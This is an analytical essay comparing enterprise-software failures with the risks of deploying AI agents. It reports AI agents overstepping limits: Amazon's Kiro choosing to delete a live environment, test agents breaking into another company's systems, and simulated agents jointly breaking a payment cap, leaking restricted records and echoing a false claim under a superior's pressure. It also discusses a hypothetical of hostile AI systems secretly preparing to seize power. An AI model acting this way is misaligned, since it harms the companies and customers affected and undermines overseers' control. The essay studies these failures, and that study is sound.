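An organisation that tests agents separately may miss what happens when they work together. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built simulated workplaces to study this. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI agents.

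In one simulation, a customer contacted five service agents in turn, including agents for billing, complaints and customer retention. Each could pay compensation up to its own limit, and a sixth agent reviewed larger requests. A shared rule capped each customer's total at US$40 a quarter. Five payments of US$10 could each be acceptable but together exceed the cap.

The agents could look up earlier payments, but they often didn't. They broke the shared cap in 47 of 60 runs, and all ten models tested did so at least once. When the instructions put more pressure on performance, the agents paid more and checked the payment history less often.

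Each model had three runs under each of two levels of pressure. GPT-5.6 Terra broke the cap in two of its six runs, so it must have both kept and broken the cap under at least one level of pressure. Another model played the customer, and differences in its messages may explain some of this variation. Even so, a company that ran the test only once could easily have seen Terra pass.

Ma and colleagues then used other agents to diagnose the fault and change the workflow's controls. The cap held in all 20 runs of the repaired version, although they tested it with only one model. Further audits found other possible problems in nine of those runs. An ERP system could enforce such a cap by adding up the customer's payments before releasing another one. Companies may therefore be safer if they let agents propose payments and have conventional software enforce the limit.

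The researchers designed the simulation to make this problem possible, so 78 per cent is not an estimate of how often real companies' agents overspend. The simulation does show that checking each agent against its own limit is not enough.

The chain reactions that may explain the largest IT overruns start with a faulty component. AI agents could cause harm without one, because payments that are each within the paying agent's limit could add up to a harmful total.

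In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, one agent's errors passed through a second agent. A specialist agent with access to restricted records answered questions forwarded by the second agent. The specialist could have asked what the recipient was allowed to see, but never did. The second agent passed on 70 of the 73 improper disclosures it received, and restricted information reached someone who was not entitled to it in 70 of 90 runs.

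In a simulated sales process, incorrect information appeared during a handover in 96 cases, but later steps stopped it from reaching the customer in 60 of them. The simulation of IT overruns, by contrast, assumed that every fault passed in full to every dependent component. With agents, the damage seems to depend heavily on whether the next step checks what it receives.

In a fourth simulation, agents reviewed an incident that somebody had falsely blamed on an outside supplier. They repeated the false claim in 1.7 per cent of runs when it came from an intern and in 20 per cent when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. They also opened fewer records when the vice-president made the claim, so replacing human reviewers with agents would not necessarily make a project's reviews more independent.

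### One supplier's change can affect many companies

Many organisations use SAP or Oracle, but Birmingham's failure didn't disrupt other councils' accounts, because the worst problems came from its own installation. Companies whose agents run on the same model share more of their risk, because a change by the model's supplier can affect all of them on the same day, including those that tested carefully.

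A smaller version of this happened in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

- A lower default level of reasoning, which Anthropic reversed after 34 days.
- A fault that repeatedly discarded the agent's earlier reasoning, which took 15 days to fix.
- An instruction to write more briefly, which made the agent worse at programming and lasted four days.

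The second change had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. The third had shown no decline in weeks of testing, and only a broader set of tests later revealed a 3 per cent drop. The harm was limited because the changes did not affect agents that companies had built directly on Anthropic's programming interface. But users of the affected products got a worse agent without having changed anything.

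AI agents that share a model can fail at many companies at once. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of an agent failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one company has a failure on an average day. If they all come from a shared model, all 100 companies have a failure on the same day, about once every 100 days, and none do on the other days. The average is the same, but 100 companies looking for temporary staff at once would struggle to find them, which makes premature deployment more dangerous. Internet-based ERP systems also receive updates from their vendors, so the difference is one of degree.

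A company can also start using agents without a board decision. Grigorev needed nobody's approval to combine his two websites. A board might not have made a better choice, since nobody documented the decision to launch Phoenix, but a formal decision at least gives someone an occasion to ask about backups.

### How fast agents are improving

A company that waits a year for an AI agent will probably get a much better one, whereas a company that waits a year for a late ERP system gets roughly the system it ordered. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives staff estimates of how often agents complete their assigned research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, EconoTimes reports.

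OpenAI acknowledges that part of the increase may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success also varied greatly by task. From August to mid-October, it was 79 per cent for monitoring the training of new models but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished ones. Companies should therefore not assume that an agent that has improved at one job has improved equally at another.

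Other evidence points to rapid progress. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

Rapid improvement is a reason to wait, because a later product will be better. But it may also lead a manager to launch too early and rely on the next model to fix the faults. That is risky, because failures can remain common even when the success rate doubles. In OpenAI's figures, which show such a doubling, the share of tasks that agents failed to complete alone fell only from 77 to 54 per cent in seven months, a reduction of about 30 per cent.

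If its mistakes fell at the same pace, a refund agent that was right 93 per cent of the time would take about two years to reach 98 per cent. Refunds are a very different task, so the actual time could be far shorter or longer. The calculation shows only that an agent's success rate on hard tasks can double without quickly removing its last few errors on easy ones.

Improvement makes an early launch less dangerous only if the company keeps the harm small in the meantime and tests each new model.

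### Large rewrites that succeeded

Programmers used to consider rewriting a large, working program one of the worst mistakes a software company could make. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists five companies or projects that took on such rewrites in 2026, including Shopify, Discord and GitHub.

GitHub used Copilot to translate the software that runs its Copilot agent into the programming language Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that this was not affordable before agents. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks, and GitHub kept releasing new versions of the product throughout. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, questions headlines that credited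 the migration to one engineer and US$120,000 of AI use.

GitHub divided the work into 128 sets of changes, which went through automated tests and human review. If those sets contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Nobody could closely review nearly nine sets of that size a week, so the automated tests probably did much of the checking.

The translation of Bun, a set of tools for programmers, was faster still. In one stage, 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines in about two days, and each set of changes went through two critical reviews, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. The translated code did not yet run, and the agents spent about 12 more hours fixing about 1,600 errors. Willison (2026) later found traces of the new version in the released Claude Code program and concluded that this version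 was running on millions of devices. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

These cases are strong evidence that using agents for large, important work isn't always premature. But the developers had the unusual advantage of an old program that already showed what the new one should do. They could compare the two, as companies do when they run old and new payroll systems in parallel. An agent that negotiates with suppliers has no such reference. A rewrite also leaves the old version available if the new one fails. Abandoned rewrites probably get less publicity, so these cases don't show how often rewrites succeed.

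### Two lessons that practitioners draw from ERP

People who work with business software disagree about what the history of ERP predicts for agents. *The Same 3 Failures That Sank ERP Can Sink Your AI Agents*, a newsletter essay by a former supply-chain director at an aircraft manufacturer, predicts that companies will repeat the mistakes it blames for failed projects: launching everything at once, moving uncleaned data into the new system and having no full-time manager or team. It says that 55 to 75 per cent of ERP projects fail and that 70 to 88 per cent of AI pilots fail to reach production, but it doesn't name a study for either range.

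Those percentages deserve little weight, but the three causes are sensible. Agents that read duplicated or outdated records will make bad decisions, and somebody has to be responsible for the agents after the pilot. Launching everything at once is the easiest of the three to avoid with an agent. The essay declares no commercial interest, but such warnings are useful advertising for anyone who sells advice.

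Naukam is more optimistic in *If AI agents feel impossible right now, you weren't around for ERP*. He argues that ERP was slow and painful in the 1990s before it became a normal part of business, and that agents are now in a similar early phase. He runs Gorilla Logic, a software consultancy that benefits when companies persist with difficult AI projects.

ERP did become normal, and the median ERP project finished slightly under budget, which partly supports Naukam. But a technology's later success does not make every early launch wise. Queensland Health's payroll system eventually worked, but only with a great deal of manual effort. Naukam himself points out that ERP buyers had mature products to install, while companies building agents have no established design to follow. These companies therefore have reason to be more cautious than ERP buyers needed to be.

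Both predictions could be right, since agents could become as common as ERP systems while some companies lose a great deal by introducing them badly. Naukam's advice to let teams experiment and fail safely is good as long as the agents can't delete live data or send money. A pilot, which the essay prefers, would help a company find out when to relax those limits.

### Which causes of ERP failure carry over

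Among the causes of ERP failures, the pressures on people apply most fully to AI agents, because a manager who fears reporting bad news faces the same risk whatever the software. Causes that depended on the size and timing of a single launch are the least relevant.

| Cause of ERP failures | Does it carry over? | Why | Evidence about agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings do not reach or persuade decision-makers | Fully | The people and their incentives are much the same | Inferred, with some support from simulations |
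| Experienced staff leave too early | Fully | Without them, the company can't check the agent or replace it | Documented plans for early cuts; harm mostly inferred |
| Organisations cut testing short | Fully | Agents need more repeated tests, and a launch may have no formal test stage | Surveyed |
| Buyers rely on vendors' promises | Partly | A buyer can cheaply try an agent on its own cases first | Documented in a few cases |
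| Escalation of commitment | Partly | Trials cost less, but managers may already have promised savings | Inferred |
| Faults spread between connected parts | Partly | Agents can pass errors on, but later checks can stop them | Documented in simulations |
| Everyone has to switch at once | Not at all | A company can start with one task or a few customers | Documented in practitioners' talks |
| A failing old system forces the launch | Not at all, in most cases | Staff can usually keep doing the work | Inferred |

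The last two differences depend on what the company does. If the shop gives its agent every refund on the first day, it switches everyone at once. If it dismisses its clerks before the agent is reliable, it can no longer fall back on them.

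## Whether organisations learn from failed IT projects

The causes of ERP failure that carry over to AI agents would be less worrying if organisations reliably learned from earlier failures, but the evidence that they do is mixed. IT cost overruns did not shrink measurably between 2002 and 2014, and Queensland has launched two more troubled systems since its payroll failure. Birmingham, however, was much more careful with its second launch than with its first.

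### Four tests of learning

Organisations usually promise to learn from a failure. A spokesperson for Birmingham City Council did so when the auditor's report on its ERP system came out, as Local Government Lawyer reported. Four tests help to distinguish such a promise from a change in practice:

- The stated cause includes the decision to launch. A council that blames only its data may clean the data next time and still launch without testing.
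- The remedy binds later projects. A rule against launching with an untested ledger still applies after everyone who remembers the failure has left.
- Other organisations adopt the remedy. Most organisations replace their payroll system only once in a decade or two, so they have few failures of their own to learn from.
- Similar failures become rarer.

The most important test of learning is whether failures become rarer, but this is hard to judge for a single organisation. Suppose one in ten large launches fails badly, and a state government makes four launches in 15 years. Even if it has learned nothing from an earlier failure, it has a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) of avoiding another. An outsider can apply the other tests to a single project, but an organisation could pass them with a remedy that doesn't work.

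### IT cost overruns did not shrink

Flyvbjerg and colleagues looked for a trend in overruns across the 13 years of their data. They ran a regression on the logarithm of each project's overrun and got a p-value of 0.737. If there were no underlying trend, chance alone would produce an apparent trend at least as large as theirs about 74 per cent of the time.

The result is evidence against rapid improvement but doesn't prove that nothing improved. Organisations might have become better at testing without becoming better at estimating costs. A few enormous overruns also make a trend harder to detect, although taking logarithms reduces that problem. On the other hand, the sample leaves out abandoned projects, so if organisations had learned to stop their worst projects early, the overruns in the data should have become smaller. The data end in 2014, so they can't be used to judge whether organisations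 have improved since.

Kalle Lyytinen and Daniel Robey argued in *Learning Failure in Information Systems Development* (1999) that organisations fail to learn from software projects because of limits on how much they can understand about complex work, weak incentives to learn, the way they are organised, and gaps in education. They also argued that some organisations learn to fail, by coming to expect poor results and accepting beliefs that excuse them. The article is theoretical and can't show how common these obstacles are, but the incentive problem is easy to see. A manager who writes an honest account of a failed project may damage her career, while the benefit goes to whoever runs the next project, perhaps ten years later.

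Chesterman reported that some witnesses at the Queensland Health inquiry denied responsibility for the payroll failure and some called the system a success. The second view has some basis, because the system did eventually pay people and a contract change had deemed it to have passed acceptance testing. But someone who believes the system was a success has no reason to act differently next time. These witnesses also had plenty of time to reconsider, since the inquiry began almost three years after the launch, and the consulting firm KPMG and the state's auditor-general had already reviewed the project.

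### Companies and rocket launchers that learned from failure

Judy Scott and Iris Vessey compared two American companies that installed SAP's R/3 software in the 1990s in *Implementing Enterprise Resource Planning Systems* (2000). Dow Corning, which made silicone products, recovered from early failure and completed its project. FoxMeyer, a drug distributor, did not recover and went bankrupt in 1996. Scott and Vessey emphasise how the companies responded to problems. Two cases can suggest this explanation but can't test it, since the companies differed in many other ways. Financial trouble alone does not explain the difference, though, because Dow Corning was under bankruptcy protection owing to lawsuits over breast implants.

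In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations across the orbital launch industry. They examined how an organisation's earlier successes and failures were related to the chance that its next launch would succeed. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and they forgot the lessons of failure more slowly.

One possible reason is that a failed launch forces an organisation to investigate. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, a special commission reviewed 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Launch failures are also hard to conceal, as University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) points out. A company with a bad finance system can often hide the problem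 by paying staff to correct the accounts by hand.

The rocket study may overstate how much organisations learned. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the usual statistical method on simulated data in which nobody learned anything, and the method still found strong evidence of learning.

Companies can appear to learn from failure even when their results are due to chance. Suppose 100 companies each launch two rockets, and every launch has a 50 per cent chance of failing regardless of earlier results. About 50 companies fail the first time, and about 25 of these fail again, so this group's failure rate falls from 100 to 50 per cent. Among the companies that succeeded the first time, the rate rises from 0 to 50 per cent. Someone comparing each company's two launches could wrongly conclude that companies learn from failure and become careless after success.

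The same article then applied improved methods to liver transplants and found no direct evidence of learning from failure. Because transplants differ from rocket launches, this doesn't refute Madsen and Desai's result, but that result supports learning less strongly than it first appears.

### Surgeons learned more from other surgeons' failures

Individuals and organisations may learn differently. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), by Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino, used ten years of data on more than 6,500 operations by 71 heart surgeons who were adopting a new technique. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from other surgeons' failures than from other surgeons' successes.

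KC and colleagues explain this by people's tendency to credit their own successes to skill and blame their own failures on circumstances, but to do the opposite when judging others. A surgeon whose patient dies may conclude that the patient was too ill to save, and so see no reason to change technique. When a colleague's patient dies, the same surgeon is more likely to look for the colleague's mistake and then avoid it. The surgeon also repeats what worked in their own successful operation, but may attribute a colleague's success to an easy case.

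This explanation is an inference from surgical records, which don't show what the surgeons were thinking. The study also calls for some caution because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding that she had committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. But the bias in the rocket example would make people appear to learn from their own failures, so it can't easily explain why these surgeons apparently learned so little from theirs.

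If the same is true of software projects, a manager may learn more from an inquiry into someone else's project than from a review of her own. Managers of a failed project can blame many circumstances. IBM blamed Queensland's data and changing requirements, while state officials blamed IBM. An outside investigator can make such explanations harder to maintain. This may be partly why organisations in the rocket industry seemed to learn from their own failures when the surgeons did not.

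However, publishing an inquiry does not ensure that other organisations learn from it. Almost 31 months after Chesterman's report, Canada launched Phoenix with functions removed and tests skipped. An official can read about another government's disaster and blame it on that government, its supplier or its software.

### Four later projects

Repeat projects can show whether organisations learn, because the same organisation or government faces a similar decision after a public failure. The table applies the four tests to Birmingham's second installation, Canada's replacement for Phoenix and two later systems in Queensland.

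| Later project | Does the stated cause include the launch decision? | Does the remedy bind later projects? | Have others adopted the remedy? | Have similar failures become rarer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland Health's finance system (2019) | Yes | No, auditors only recommended it | No clear sign | No, though this one did less harm |
| Queensland's child-safety system (2025) | Partly | No sign of this yet | Too early to tell | No |
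| Birmingham's second installation (2026) | Yes for the auditor, not clearly for the council | Only within this project | Some promise similar care | Promising so far |
| Canada's replacement for Phoenix (not yet in use) | Yes | Partly, through independent reviews | Unclear | Too early to tell |

### Queensland Health's finance system

Queensland Health replaced its 22-year-old finance and stock system on 1 August 2019, more than nine years after its payroll failure. The Queensland Audit Office's *Queensland Health's new finance and supply chain management system* (2020) found that neither the department nor any of the 16 regional health services had finished preparing when their chief executives declared them ready, with caveats. The programme's board approved the launch because there were plans to manage the risks.

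Soon after the launch, staff had to check and correct invoice details by hand because the scanning software had not been trained enough to read suppliers' invoices reliably. Some suppliers sent the same invoice several times in the hope of getting paid, which made the backlog worse. Late payments peaked at A$335 million in October 2019. The department later found that it had paid 1,836 invoices twice, at a cost of A$6.5 million, and began to recover the money.

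Ordering also went wrong because the new system counted single items where the old one had counted boxes. A hospital that entered "1" for gloves was now ordering one glove instead of a box of 100. Some hospitals then ordered too much to protect themselves from errors and delays, which put more strain on the warehouses. The department had explained the change in advance, but staff were used to ordering the old way. Practice orders before the launch would probably have exposed the problem. The department didn't let hospitals choose their units until March 2020.

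The launch and four months of extra support cost an additional A$33.5 million. Queensland Health was assessing itself when it reported little or no effect on patient care, but the harm does seem much smaller than in 2010. Better practice may have had little to do with this, because suppliers can usually wait a month for payment more easily than nurses can wait for wages. The project had also been delayed several times, so the department was not determined to meet its original date at any cost.

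The Queensland Audit Office recommended clarifying who is responsible for getting ready and putting a senior department executive in charge of each future project across the health system. This addresses the cause well, since 17 organisations had shared the preparation and none had completed it. But the recommendation was specific to health and did not directly apply to the state's child-safety department, which was about to start a large project of its own.

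### Queensland's child-safety system

That project, Unify, was meant to manage the cases of children at risk. An outside contractor began developing it in 2020. The department took over in 2022 and reduced the system's scope in 2023 and again in 2024, when it removed important reporting functions. Unify went live in April 2025 and has cost A$183 million, according to Information Age. Staff gave it an approval rating of 1.79 out of 10.

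By September, 40 per cent of new child-protection cases were overdue. The state assigned nine workers to the backlog, and by February 2026 the overdue share had fallen to 0.6 per cent. The state had not yet rebuilt the missing functions, so the extra staff evidently made up for some of the software's faults. The state then brought in 120 people to repair the system.

A Deloitte review concluded that the decisions to cut functions had led to Unify's failure. Phoenix's executives made similar cuts to stay within budget. Amanda Camm, the minister who approved Unify's launch, said she had not known about Unify's cuts and that officials had described the system as ready in briefings. Phoenix's executives had given their Deputy Minister a similar assurance. Camm also blamed decisions made before she took office. Planners of the next project most need to know why a minister could approve a launch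 without seeing a list of what the system could not do.

One of Queensland's strongest responses to the payroll failure was to ban IBM from state IT work, from 2013 to 2025 according to Information Age. The ban restricted only which suppliers later projects could use. It could not have prevented Unify's failure, because the department completed that system itself.

### Birmingham's second installation

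PQ Magazine's *IT fiasco exposed in new report* reports that Birmingham council's auditor, Grant Thornton, examined the decision to go live in April 2022, including the level of risk at the time. The steering committee had approved the launch without assessing the financial impact or the test results, according to Novaknown. Four central parts of the system had not been tested at all: the main ledger, supplier payments, debts owed to the council, and bank reconciliation.

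The council's own summary in June 2025 was less direct, blaming flawed configuration, too little redesign of its processes, inadequate testing and poor change management, as The Stack reported. These were all real problems, but the list omits the people who knew about them and launched anyway. Quest Oracle Community's *How You Move Matters More Than Whether You Move* (2026), a training session for Oracle's customers, does include overruled warnings among the causes. It also claims that the technology "was never the problem", a conclusion that suits people encouraging organisations to move to Oracle.

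The best evidence that Birmingham learned is that it postponed a launch rather than lower its testing standard. In September 2025 it delayed one launch in the repair programme because only 73.3 per cent of tests had passed and ten severe defects remained. Slashdot's *Disastrous Oracle Implementation At Europe's Largest City Council* quotes a news report that gives the required standard as a 95 per cent pass rate and no severe defects. Queensland had relaxed its standard in a similar position.

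The council also put more of its own people on the project. Computer Weekly reports that by January 2026 more than 100 full-time employees were working on it, and the council was paying for agency staff to do some of their usual jobs. This helped the council keep people who knew both its work and its new software. But Grant Thornton found that, six months before the launch, the council still had no well-established process for ensuring that its finance data were ready to move.

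The council was also still publicly optimistic. On 1 December 2025 its leader, John Cotton, said that the Oracle work "remains on track to meet key deadlines" (Birmingham City Council, 2025). Within two months the council had postponed the launch from April to July. His statement did less harm this time because it did not determine the launch date.

The second installation was also smaller. The council left schools out after the first system had kept head teachers waiting months to learn their budgets. Bailiffs had threatened some schools over unpaid bills, according to Schools Week's *Birmingham withdraws schools from £100m IT system*. Reducing the scope was sensible, but it makes the two launches harder to compare. The programme director's report of no serious faults also covers only the first few months.

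It is too early to know whether Birmingham will remain as careful. A 2014 review criticised how the council was run, and a later improvement panel found considerable progress in many areas. Yet many of the same concerns remained almost a decade later, according to the *Commissioners' Assurance Plan* (2026). Central government sent in the commissioners after the council's financial collapse in 2023, and they hope to finish by October 2028. The next large project after they leave will be a better test of whether the council has changed.

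Other organisations say they want to avoid similar problems. Imperial College London has consulted organisations at different stages of their own Oracle rollouts and promises to launch its new system only after checking that it is ready. The Scottish Government published *Shared services programme*, a closure report on the first phase of its own programme, partly so that other public bodies could learn from it. These are good signs, but a promise to wait until a system is ready becomes harder to keep when the project runs late.

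### Canada's replacement for Phoenix

Canada still uses Phoenix, more than ten years after its launch. In 2025 the government chose software from Dayforce, a payroll company, to replace it, and plans to move departments over in stages.

The Auditor General faulted the decision to launch Phoenix, and the government has since accepted the need for independent reviews and acknowledged that it cut staff too early. Its plans for the new system address several causes of the Phoenix failure, but the plans for Phoenix had also included a pilot. The government will find it harder to act on these lessons if the new system has serious defects shortly before a launch date that ministers have announced and extending Phoenix is expensive.

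### What aviation has that business software mostly lacks

An airline can't choose whether to disclose a crash. International rules require the country where a serious accident happens to investigate it, in order to prevent further accidents and not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates but does not regulate airlines, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline and the manufacturer. It publishes its findings, and the regulator can then order every operator of the same type of aircraft to make a repair.

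This system helps aviation pass all four tests. Investigators have no launch decision of their own to defend, orders bind even operators that have never had the accident, and competitors learn of the danger whether or not the airline wants them to. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that the worldwide risk of death fell about 39-fold, from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, navigation and training also contributed to the decline.

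When business software fails, a private company can usually settle with its supplier and publish nothing. Even Birmingham City Council has released only part of what it knows. The auditor's separate report on the suppliers remains legally privileged, so other councils can't learn what the auditor concluded about firms they might hire. In March 2025 councillors voted down a proposal for an independent inquiry, and by November 2026 the council had announced no claim against any supplier and no payment from one, according to Novaknown.

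American law handles this conflict by barring the safety board's accident reports from use as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for the board to publish its conclusions without deciding who should pay. Birmingham, by contrast, has kept the conclusions about its suppliers private to protect a possible claim. This may be reasonable for the council, which wants its money back, but the public is worse off without those conclusions.

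Lawsuits can also make organisations reluctant to admit mistakes. In October 2022 Birmingham signed certificates stating that Evosys and Insight had completed their work, although many problems remained. When the council later challenged the work, Evosys used the certificates in its defence. After an experience like that, customers and suppliers have reason to be careful about what they write down, including facts an investigator would need.

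Business software would be harder to investigate than aircraft. Two planes of the same model are nearly identical, while two councils may configure the same Oracle product so differently that a fault in one does not exist in the other. Launch decisions are more alike across organisations, so an investigator could compare who saw the test results, which defects were open and who had the power to delay. Aviation also collects reports of near misses through a confidential scheme that NASA has run for American pilots and other aviation staff since 1976. People who report an unintentional violation can often avoid a penalty. A payroll clerk who notices a dangerous fault before launch has no comparable place to report it.

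A crash is also easier to define than a software failure. Some governments have begun to require reports of serious AI incidents, but for most business software there is no agreed point at which slow payments or wrong accounts become an accident. Payroll failures would be among the easier ones to define. A government could require any large employer to report a pay run in which more than 5 per cent of staff received the wrong amount. Under that rule, Canada would have had to report Phoenix after the pay of 6 April 2016, which had errors for 30 per cent of employees, two weeks before the other 67 departments joined. But auditors calculated that figure only later, so the rule would also have to make employers count their errors.

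## Whether AI agent failures have changed practice

After an outage involving its coding agent Kiro, Amazon began requiring a second review for access to live systems, though it denied that AI was the cause. After agents it was testing broke into another company's systems, OpenAI twice paused work on some of its models and wrote new safety rules. It is too early to say that similar failures have become rarer. The new incident-reporting laws don't cover most companies that use agents.

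### The dispute over warning shots

People who study the risks of advanced AI have long disagreed about what a limited, visible failure would change. Some expect it to make companies more careful and governments more willing to cooperate. Others expect people to argue about what happened, fix one fault and carry on.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He wrote that researchers will be able to learn a lot from experiments and failures before they build a system whose failure would be irreversible, although they will still have to get that system right the first time.

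A related argument is that the most overconfident AI systems will act first. Suppose 100 hostile systems are secretly preparing to seize power, and each needs ten years to prepare. If their estimates of the time needed average ten years, with a standard deviation of two, the lowest will be about five. The system with that estimate would probably fail, and people would then know to look for the others. This argument is weaker if the systems are copies of one model, since they may all make the same estimate. A feeble attempt might also reassure people.

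Companies that overestimate AI agents will tend to deploy them first, so many early failures should happen at careless companies. More cautious companies could learn from those failures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason for doubt in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to react, and that AI would provide no such signal. He cited a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky was writing about how people would recognise that very capable AI was near, but an ambiguous failure raises the same problem. A manager who sees other companies keep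 using their agents after an outage may conclude that the outage wasn't serious.

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute noted that governments had not banned gain-of-function research even after Covid-19 had killed millions of people. Such research can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Soares expected coordination on AI to be much harder.

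Covid-19 is an imperfect test because scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, so governments had no agreed laboratory failure to respond to. Sceptics could fairly reply that the cause of an AI failure will probably be disputed too. The American government did order a pause in funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began.

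Companies can respond to failures more easily than governments can, because a company can change its own practice without anyone else's agreement. If companies don't learn from their agents' failures, international cooperation after a failure looks less likely, though we could infer little about governments from companies that do learn.

### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched Kiro in July 2025. In mid-December, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, which was summarising a Financial Times report of February 2026. That report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, drew on four sources and included Amazon's first reply. Amazon then published a longer statement.

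| | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and rebuild a live environment | An engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Approval | The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Extent | A system used by customers was down for 13 hours | One cost-tracking service, in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
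| Other incidents | At least one more involved Amazon's AI tools | The claim that a second event affected AWS is false |

The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. The engineer's permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to carry it out. The outage would probably not have happened without both.

Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary program with the same permissions could have caused the same damage, but it goes too far in calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved" (quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). An engineer asked to make a change would often hesitate before deleting a live environment. Before giving agents such permissions, a company needs to know whether they are as likely to stop.

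Amazon's position on the second incident is harder to interpret. It first said that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that something did happen. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident affected only an internal system, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

Public records of the outage cannot reliably replace an investigation. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes Kiro's changes as unauthorised. But the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and Amazon blamed overly broad permissions. A company that relied on the entry might look for ways to stop agents from breaking rules, when it would be more useful to check what the rules allow.

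Amazon's remedy for the outage was better than its explanation. It made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so a second person can catch an engineer's or agent's mistake before it affects customers. The Decoder reports that Amazon also wrote an internal review of the outage. Of the four tests of learning, the rule seems to pass the second, because it binds later work. On the first, Amazon blamed the engineer's permissions and not its own decision to let agents work on live systems without a second approval, although the new rule reversed that decision.

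### Amazon's shopping site fails in March

Less than three months later, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week. One of them stopped customers from paying or seeing prices for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of the previous year. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting that was due to discuss it, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions.

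The deletion looks like explaining away, but the first draft could also have been wrong. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause unrelated to AI because its systems had let one team's error spread too far. As with Kiro, this explanation identifies a real weakness but omits the AI's contribution.

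Accounts of the remedy conflict too. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, another Financial Times report, says that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for critical systems, with temporary rules to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping business. Amazon could have introduced rules for all changes without singling out those made with AI, which would reconcile much of the reporting with its denial.

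In its statement, Amazon says only that it fixed the issue and updated internal guidance. Guidance is a weaker remedy than a compulsory review because an engineer in a hurry can forget it. The December rule may also not have applied to the shopping site, since Amazon announced it for AWS and says that AWS had no part in the March incidents. If so, Amazon had not applied the lesson from AWS to its shopping division.

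Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to avoid having the tool linked to an outage. Corey Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, thought Amazon's two rebuttals, which he dates to about 20 February and 11 March, had moved from informing readers to "coping" (Quinn (2026), *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*). But the newspapers also had an incentive to blame the AI, because an AI that destroys a system makes a better story than a badly configured role.

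Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, later told Fortune (2026) that people must review what AI produces because a company can't excuse itself to a regulator by saying "AI made a mistake". This is a good reason to hold a person responsible, but doing so doesn't explain what happened. A company that stops investigating at "user error" may never ask why its agent proposed a deletion.

Amazon continued to release and use agents after the outages. In August it released Kiro Crew, which lets developers assign work that continues without active supervision, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). In November it announced that autonomous agents had written every line of a new product, AWS Emulator. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) puts the number of agents in the thousands. The emulator imitates AWS on a developer's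 own computer, so a fault in it should do less harm than a fault in AWS itself.

Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that Amazon also revised its guidelines for engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. The change removes one incentive to use an agent where it isn't suitable, but there is no evidence that the outages prompted it.

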